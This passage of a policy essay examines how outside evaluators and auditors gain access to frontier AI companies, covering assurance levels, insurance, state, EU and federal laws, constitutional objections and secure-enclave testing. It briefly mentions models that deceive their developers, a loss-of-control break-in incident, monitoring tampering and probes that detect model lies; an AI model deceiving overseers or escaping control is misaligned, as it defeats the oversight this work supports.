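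The two repair agreements point to two risks for AI evaluators. If an access agreement lists the systems evaluators may see, they could lose access when the company replaces those systems. Evaluators also shouldn't promise to stop campaigning for a law in exchange for access, because the company would then have less reason to honor the agreement.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) is the most detailed plan for private audits of AI companies. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). His co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurer, so some of them work for organisations that could gain from more audits. They didn't all endorse every claim.

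Brundage and his colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, because a narrow audit can mislead even when every statement in it is true. A chatbot may pass its tests while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may also change a safety filter after the audit, or protect its stored weights less well than its public service. The audit should also cover computing hardware and how the company makes safety decisions.

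The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Anything the company hides; gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
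| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of hardware and sites at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

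The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with large investments soon. Level 4 is meant to satisfy people who assume the company is trying to cheat, such as governments checking compliance with an arms-control treaty. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

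At every level, a written agreement should say what auditors can examine, how they can use it, and when the company can restrict or end their access. Independent mediators should settle disputes quickly. If a company withholds something without an adequate reason, the auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. This is a good rule because a refusal then leads to a finding against the company. An audit's conclusions should also lapse when the company makes a significant change to the system.

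The proposal relies largely on insurers and government buyers to get companies to agree. Governments would settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and would buy from frontier companies only if they have explicit cover for those risks. Government contracts would also require audits, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. Officials could do some of this under powers they already have. The proposal also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, with government approval of its standards, which might well need a statute.

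Payment is a weak point, since companies usually pay their own auditors and can look for lenient ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that Brundage suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them. In August 2026 it tested a small Gemini model on Google's machines without payment, using a method that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Much of the cost was staff time spent on legal agreements and code checks, so a standard contract could make such tests cheaper.

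### Do insurers or large customers demand audits yet?

A few insurers already want an outside assessment before they cover AI. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes a small market. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay out if a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems to decide what to cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) uses certification. These are useful beginnings, but they fall far short of an insurer demanding to place inspectors inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

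Other insurers are becoming more cautious. The law firm Fenwick says some are excluding AI risks or narrowing their cover in policies for 2026, while others are raising premiums or asking more questions. An insurer that excludes a risk has no financial reason to inspect it.

The insurer's discount also has to cover the cost of the audit. If a developer pays $5 million a year for cover and a level 2 audit costs $1 million, the discount must be at least 20%. A developer might also decide not to insure against a disaster at all, since it can't pay out more than it owns and the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

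Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees more promise in insurance against AI catastrophes than in ordinary AI insurance. Insurers can make companies safer by inspecting them and setting conditions, but being insured can also make companies careless, and competing insurers may charge too little to win business. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the few large developers it covers. He doesn't expect one to appear without a law that makes developers buy catastrophe insurance and bars them from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. He works for AIUC, though it didn't fund the research. If he is right, insurance can enforce access to frontier companies only with a new statute.

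Large customers have already made one kind of outside audit normal. Many businesses won't buy online software without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls, such as those for data security. No statute requires these reports, but OpenAI and Anthropic both provide them. Customers insist on the reports because a leak of their data would hurt them. There is little public evidence that they also demand audits of whether a model could deceive its developer or escape its control.

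### A contract that could survive bad news

An access contract still binds a company after its chief executive changes. The greater risks are that the contract expires, or that a merger or reorganisation moves the models to a company that never signed it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, for example, lasts four months and will probably end before a new chief executive could break it. Access contracts should therefore last several years and bind whoever takes over the models.

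A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings may wait for the contract to end and then choose a different evaluator. The contract could prevent this by requiring the company to decide on renewal before it sees the evaluator's conclusions, or by letting a neutral body pick the next evaluator. The company should be able to end access early only for listed reasons, such as a leak. If the evaluator disputed the reason, an arbitrator would decide within days. Until then, the evaluator would keep any access that the alleged breach didn't make dangerous.

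The contract should give the evaluator the same access as the company's own risk staff, including to any tools they get later. That would avoid the gap that opened in the carmakers' agreement when cars began sending data wirelessly. The contract should also cover investigations after an accident, when the company has most to hide, and reserve the largest deposit for them. The evaluator needs the right to publish both its findings and a list of what the company refused to show. It also needs money set aside for legal costs, because a small nonprofit can't afford a long legal fight with an AI company.

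The evaluator and the company could still agree to ignore a breach. That would be harder if the contract named an outside organisation that could enforce it and had to consent to any change.

A company that is free to refuse binding access terms will want something in return, and the most useful offer may be the same promise from its rivals. Each developer could agree to admit evaluators on condition that the others did too, and every signatory could enforce the agreement, though competition lawyers would have to check the terms. Rivals have the money to sue and a strong interest in catching violations. But they might also agree to relax the terms together, so the contract would still need to give an outsider the power to object.

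## What do laws on access require, and do they deliver it?

Several American states and the European Union now have laws on outside scrutiny of frontier AI, but most of these laws don't require companies to give anyone access. Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to give an auditor access, and that requirement doesn't start until 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses it access to a model. None of these laws gives a right of access to researchers not chosen by the company or a government.

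### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to put safety duties on large AI developers and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

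Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The company must then follow its framework. From January 1, 2028, it also has to hire an auditor every year, and the audit goes like this:

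1. The company picks the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs experience of working with experts on frontier model safety.
2. The company hands over "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the act. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may forbid copying and restrict note-taking.
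3. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any serious departures and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without giving the secret away.

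The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. If they ask to see more, the act still lets the company keep its redactions.

Step 2 gives the auditor far less than employee-level access. It provides materials, but the act doesn't mention interviews with staff or use of the models. An auditor could argue that running a model is "reasonably necessary", but a company could answer that the audit concerns compliance with a document, and that documents are enough to check it.

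The auditor also has to judge only whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good, so a company that promises little will find the audit easy to pass. But the audit covers a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who reads both the public and private versions of a risk report should therefore notice when they leave different impressions, as METR did with Anthropic's.

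Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A level 2 audit would cost roughly the same on Brundage's estimates, so a company that cared only about money would have little reason to prefer the audit to the first fine. The act makes it an offence not to have an audit, but not to obstruct one. To penalise obstruction, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without proper access doesn't count as an audit.

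The act forbids companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal officials, or to colleagues with authority to deal with it. It does not mention reports to the auditor, so this part of the law would not clearly protect an employee dismissed over how he communicated with an outside evaluator, the situation Tomek Korbak describes.

Lawmakers added some of these limits late. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified what the audit should include, who may do it and how to protect proprietary information, in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. Lawmakers also moved the start of the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. The act itself takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins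 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so nobody has to admit an auditor during its first year.

### Reports, registries and a study

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by reporting that none did. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to reduce both the risk of entrenching bad rules by acting too early and the risk of leaving people exposed by waiting. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check the claims. This is a sensible plan for legislators who don't yet know what to require, though officials will depend heavily on what companies choose to record.

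New York nearly adopted an audit law before Illinois did. The original RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version dropped both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The duties that remain in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are to publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and send regular risk summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The fines match those in Illinois. A senator introduced a new bill on third-party verification in May 2026, but FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) records no action since the bill was referred to a committee.

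California added two laws in September 2026 that don't mandate audits, though people could easily think they do. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating *independent verification organizations*, auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have one modest incentive to get an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can treat an audit done to the agency's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

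The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). In SB 813, that term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses it the same way, a doctoral student testing a chatbot from her own account is probably safe, but a nonprofit that checks a developer's compliance would have to register and pay a fee, even though the registry gives auditors no access to the systems they would audit.

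Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for verification organisations, and perhaps license them, and to report by November 1, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026)). The study's budget was $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)). Transparency Coalition, which offered input on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The article's title groups Virginia and California with Illinois, which overstates what those two states have done.

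### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any American law now in force. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The Commission can do this when a company's documents aren't enough to show whether it is obeying the act, or to investigate large-scale risks, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts.

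The Commission can use its own staff or appoint outside experts, including members of that panel. It can ask for access through an API or by deeper technical means, and for source code. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €100 billion in turnover could owe €3 billion. In Illinois, the fine for a first such refusal would be at most $1 million.

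The AI Act's duties on new general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. In the four months since, it doesn't appear to have fined anyone or forced a company to give access to a model under the act. That is unsurprising, since its first fine under the Digital Services Act came about three years after the EU adopted that law.

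The act leaves two large gaps in access. First, it applies to models on the EU market, so it mostly doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally. Apollo Research's case for embedding evaluators rests heavily on the danger from such models. Second, the appointed experts work for the Commission. Outside researchers who suspect that a model deceives its users can send the Commission their evidence, but they can't require the Commission or the company to give them access to the model.

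### The code of practice

A voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act comes closer to helping her. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies have to show that they are meeting the act's duties, and they can do this by following the code or in some other way.

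Before releasing a model that poses large-scale risks, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable.

Signatories promise that, after releasing a model, they will give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Each company publishes its criteria for judging applications and promises not to train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

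Signatories to the code also commit not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, well short of the 90 days usual in software.

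On paper, this is the nearest thing to a default of access in any official document on AI. It covers applicants the company doesn't know and a version of the model that customers never see. But the company decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and writes the criteria, and rejected applicants have nobody to appeal to. The Commission could consider a broken promise when it judges whether a company has met its duties under the act, but an applicant can't require it to.

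### The bill OpenAI partly supports

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill waiting in two House committees.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to hire an auditor every year if, over the past three years, they have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. The audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the auditor would have access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents.

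Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a verifier holding a federal licence. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and not only whether it follows its own plan. It would report at least every six months and cover models used only inside the company. Several details address problems that METR and the other invited evaluators have already met:

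- The verifier sends each report to the government and the company at the same moment, so the company can't soften it first.
- The report must describe any serious limit on what the verifier could see.
- If officials think a redaction goes too far, the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security reviews it within 30 days.
- A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend development or use of the model.

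Under this bill, a company that kept a verifier out would face a fine of up to $1 million for each day it did so. A court could also order the company to let the verifier in, so the bill, unlike the Illinois act, could produce access.

Whether a company must report an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. Illinois requires a company to report a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but not when the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Under these rules, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement for loss of control, so it would probably cover the incident. The under secretary could then order a special assessment, which is similar to what METR asked for that summer.

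In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this is the first time OpenAI has backed a federal mandate of this kind, and that the company supports only "parts of" the bill. A mandate would also apply to OpenAI's rivals, which makes it easier for a company to support than a promise it keeps alone.

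*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, argues for one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules, with the burden on the largest developers. McNerney argues that states should act because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. Congress's slow pace partly supports him. Opponents blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act hasn't left committee. If a federal standard replaced the Illinois law and proved weaker in practice, auditors would lose the only state mandate they have. Illinois has partly prepared for this by letting companies comply through a federal law only if that law includes equivalent audits.

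The FRONTIER Act would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe, so a careless verifier would mainly risk its licence. Without this protection, perhaps few firms would take the work. But the Securities Act of 1933 took the opposite approach and let investors sue auditors who had certified misleading accounts, which gives auditors a reason to check more carefully.

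An older bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the most powerful models to be tested before their release by a new programme in the Department of Energy, not by private auditors, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Who gets in?

| Law or bill | Who gets in? | Who chooses them? | How deep do they see? | Who can compel access? |
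|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An auditor, yearly | The company | Materials needed to check compliance | Attorney general, through fines |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody | No one | Published reports only | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (criteria by 2028, registry by 2029) | An auditor, if the company wants one | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | Nobody |
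| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody | No one | Published reports only | Nobody |
| Virginia HB 797 (a study) | Nobody | No one | Nothing | Nobody |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Commission staff or appointed experts | The Commission | The model and its source code | The Commission, through fines |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Independent evaluators | The company, by published criteria | Best released version, its chain of thought, least guarded version | Nobody directly |
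| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | An auditor, yearly | The company | Documents, staff and systems | Federal and some state attorneys general, through fines and court orders |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | A licensed verifier, continuously | The company, among licence holders | The same, including internal use of models | The same |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Government testers | The government | Models before release | The federal government |
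| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since 2023) | An auditor, yearly | The employer | Data on who passes the screening | The city, through small fines |

Most entries in the second column are hired auditors or officials, and independent researchers appear only in the entry for the voluntary code. The Digital Services Act does give vetted researchers their own right of access, but that right is to platforms' data.

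### What happened to New York City's audits

Local Law 144 is the only audit mandate in the table with a track record. New York City passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor divides the pass rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by the rate for the most successful group. If 50% of men and 40% of women pass, the women's ratio is 0.8. Fines range from $500 to $1,500.

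For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audit results as job applicants would. Of 391 employers, 18 (just under 5%) had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to applicants.

The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules narrowed this to tools that outweigh every other factor or can overrule a person. Each employer decides for itself whether its software qualifies. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all of the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. This may be because most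 hiring software is fair, or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, found that even auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the firms that make the software. The law puts its duty on employers, although software makers hold much of the data, and it gives auditors no right to data from either.

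The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its hiring-software law in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had waited for complaints and received two in about two years. The city's hotline may be part of the reason, because it misdirected three quarters of the state auditors' test calls about hiring software. Applicants also can't complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it.

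Illinois has avoided the worst of this. Its thresholds are numerical, so a company can't easily decide that it isn't a large frontier developer. There are also few enough such developers that an official could notice a missing report, though a very thin one would be harder to notice.

### The property objection

A company might argue that compelled access takes its property. Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government has to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and two Supreme Court cases support different views of what counts as a taking.

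Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. Congress then let the agency use such data when considering rivals' applications, and disclose much of it to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. The law had guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so using or disclosing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. The court found no taking of data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew the new terms and submitted the data anyway in exchange for permission to sell a dangerous product.

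*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) helps the companies more. California had let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The court ruled by six votes to three that this was a taking, however brief the visits, because the power to keep people out is central to owning land. A statute that placed an evaluator in OpenAI's offices would be somewhat similar.

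In *Cedar Point*, the chief justice wrote that ordinary health and safety inspections will generally not be takings, because the government can make access a condition of a permit, licence or registration, and he cited *Monsanto* on the point. But American AI developers don't need a licence. Illinois will make them file a disclosure statement from 2027, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally, but a court might not accept that filing a form gives developers a benefit that justifies requiring access in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had demanded part of farmers' raisin crop and argued that they got the right to sell raisins in return. The court rejected that argument and distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are dangerous, whereas raisins are a healthy snack. AI companies that have warned the public about catastrophe would find it awkward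 to argue that *Horne* applies to them because their models aren't dangerous.

*Cedar Point* was also about people entering land, so it has little bearing on a researcher who queries a model over the internet. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property if it pays compensation, and a company may have lost very little if an auditor reads a secret document and keeps the secret.

Publication is legally riskier. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose each cigarette brand's ingredients to the state and allowed the state to publish them. The court reasoned that publication would have destroyed the value of the recipes. Laws on access can therefore let auditors see more than they may publish, as Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both do.

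Inspections must also respect the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that let police demand hotels' guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. A law that made access the default could easily meet this requirement if it gave companies that chance before any fine.

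Under these cases, a law can admit some outsiders much more easily than others. It raises few constitutional problems if it admits an auditor whom the company hires and who signs a confidentiality agreement, or an official who inspects for safety under a licence. A university researcher who chooses her own questions and wants to publish most resembles the union organiser, and a law that let her in would face the strongest challenge. Legislators who want a law to survive in court have reason to choose the hired auditor, even though the company picks and pays him. European law has its own protections for property and trade secrets, but they haven't stopped the EU from giving vetted researchers a claim to platforms' internal data.

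### Slow law, weak standards and ticked boxes

New York began enforcing Local Law 144 about a year and a half after passing it, and Illinois will take about as long to begin its audits. Frontier models change every few months, so a law that lists particular tests or systems will go out of date, as the carmakers' repair agreement did. A duty to show an auditor whatever is "reasonably necessary" should last longer.

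Fixed thresholds become outdated more easily, because a dangerous model may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations if training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to consider such efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold, but allows her only to raise it.

The complaint about weak standards is harder to answer. Illinois calls for audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but almost none exist for frontier safety. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason, according to Citizen Portal, and warned that a registry without clear standards would spread distrust. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which is not hostile to audits, also calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors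 want to know.

Financial auditing also began without good standards, and auditors did not have to count inventory until after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. If lawmakers wait for good standards before requiring AI audits, they might not get them until after a scandal. But if they require audits first, the earliest auditors will set the standards while being paid by the companies they examine. California could help, perhaps unintentionally. Its agency must finish its criteria for verifiers by January 1, 2028, the day the Illinois audits start, and Illinois auditors could use those criteria.

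The most likely failure is that audits become box-ticking. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a company has a framework, a responsible executive and a schedule of reviews, and sign the report without learning whether the models are safe. The FRONTIER Act sets a better test, which is whether the safeguards are adequate. But it defines them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody knows how to measure either. The threat of losing its licence for approving a model that turned out to be too dangerous should make a verifier careful, but it could also lose its client to a less strict verifier.

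There may be too few auditors to choose from anyway. METR's team at Anthropic took eleven weeks to answer one question about the company. If every large developer has to hire an auditor in January 2028, some will hire firms that are good at audits but new to AI, and those firms will find it easiest to check the paperwork.

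## Which restrictions on access are reasonable, and who should decide?

A default of access is worthless if companies can refuse for nearly any reason, but if they can never refuse, someone may steal a model or users' private conversations. When companies object, they mostly cite theft of the weights, trade secrets, users' privacy, dangerous knowledge, or cost. All of these can be good reasons to limit how an outsider examines a system, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse access altogether.

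### The owner's objections

A company can stop thieves from running its model without safeguards by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work there. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, and secrets that fit into a few sentences. A company can protect bulk secrets by limiting how much data leaves its machines. Weights are very large, so the same limit can protect them. If a company cites theft to refuse access to a researcher who never asked for a copy of the weights, it probably has another reason.

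Trade secrets are harder to protect when they are short enough to remember. An evaluator who learns how a company designs its training can't unlearn it, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors and chip factories already keep competing clients' secrets this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* also borrows the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that sees confidential material but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A company can also split an audit so that no single auditor sees everything.

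Nearly any internal document can pass for a trade secret, including a memo that shows managers ignoring a warning. A fair test is whether a rival could use the information to build a better product. If disclosure would only harm the company's reputation, the trade secret claim should fail.

Some restrictions protect the privacy of users who have told a chatbot about their health or marriage. The company can still give researchers access by removing names, running a search itself and sharing the counts, or letting evaluators read a sample on site. Sometimes the law limits access, since privacy rules restrict some datasets and export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A company that relies on such a rule should name it so that others can check whether it applies. Facebook cited a privacy settlement when it shut out researchers at New York University, but the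 regulator behind the settlement said Facebook had misread it.

Some tests produce dangerous knowledge, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. The company can vet the people who run these tests, keep the answers on its machines, and let evaluators publish how often the model helped but not what it wrote. A company could also cite the danger to refuse access, and this objection would be most convincing for the most dangerous models, which most need outside scrutiny. The danger should be a reason to limit who sees the answers and what they publish, but never a reason to exclude all outside researchers.

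Finally, access takes staff time and computing power. The company can cap the hours, charge for computing or ask the researcher to wait for a quieter month. Apollo Research points out that outsiders can study a training run while it is in progress, so their work need not delay a release. The company also partly controls how much work a request takes, because it can add to that work by keeping poor records or sending every question through its lawyers. It should have to estimate the hours, so that the researcher can suggest ways to reduce them.

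### How to examine a system without taking it away

The simplest method is for evaluators to work in the company's offices on its equipment. METR's staff do this at Anthropic, and Transluce planned to start at OpenAI in early December, on devices OpenAI provides. The method works for reading documents and conducting interviews as well as for testing models. But a company that owns the laptop can see what the evaluator looks at. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests, and compares them to the facilities regulators run to test car emissions.

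The company can also run tests on an outside evaluator's behalf. The evaluator sends a fixed set of questions, and the company puts them to the model and returns the answers. For training data, the evaluator can send instructions for scoring each example, and the company can return the scores with a few of the highest-scoring examples. Apollo Research said in July 2026 that developers could start piloting the question-and-answer version immediately. With that version, the evaluator can't easily follow up a strange answer, and has to trust the company to test the right model and return its answers unaltered.

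Special hardware can reduce the need for trust. A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an evaluator can use one to keep secrets from each other:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it. The chip uses them to sign messages, and anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
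2. When the enclave starts, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The company sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test questions, both encrypted. The chip also encrypts everything it holds in memory.
4. Either side can hide parts of its code from the other, provided that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
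5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

Google and the audit institute AVERI used this method in their 2026 test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, on subjects such as weapons and self-harm, came from a held-back set that no model had processed. Keeping them secret stops the developer from training on them, even by accident. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

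The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. Some of the model's software was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted code it couldn't fully inspect. Google's own service also checked the signed fingerprint. Enclaves are meant to be safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against the user, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. The test also ran on a single graphics chip, and the largest models need many.

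Companies already use enclaves for ordinary customers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside one. The method is still experimental for audits. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, list secure access for independent third parties among the problems that still need work. Even if enclaves worked perfectly, evaluators would need a separate arrangement to interview engineers.

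### What does an audit lose when access is cut?

A company that refuses full access may offer a substitute, such as more queries. Goyal and colleagues provide the best available evidence on whether this trade is fair. They simulated auditors with small neural networks called probes, and ran them 64 times at each combination of access, number of queries and probe size.

In one task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team built 1,650 small classifiers for this task. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the probe's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. The gap between groups is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor mainly needs many outputs. For this kind of audit, a company that offers more queries instead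 of access to internals is making a reasonable offer.

In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported a classifier's answer to a different question. The team scored each probe by how often it rated a faked response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries they had, so more queries could not substitute for deeper access. On average, access to the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added 0.05. The result also suggests a risk in tests that a company runs on an outsider's behalf, since the outsider may have no way to tell whether the answers are real.

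The last task was to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A company that wants to limit access could therefore reveal just one layer without weakening the audit much, at least for most of these models. Mistral was the exception. Its probes kept improving with deeper layers, and extra transcripts could make up for having no access to hidden layers.

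These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies the probe hadn't trained on. Even with full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie some probes did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. A more skilled auditor might do more with the same access. The exact numbers won't carry over to a frontier company, but whoever judges a company's offer of a substitute could first run the same comparison on an open model.

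### How chemical weapons inspectors handle secrets

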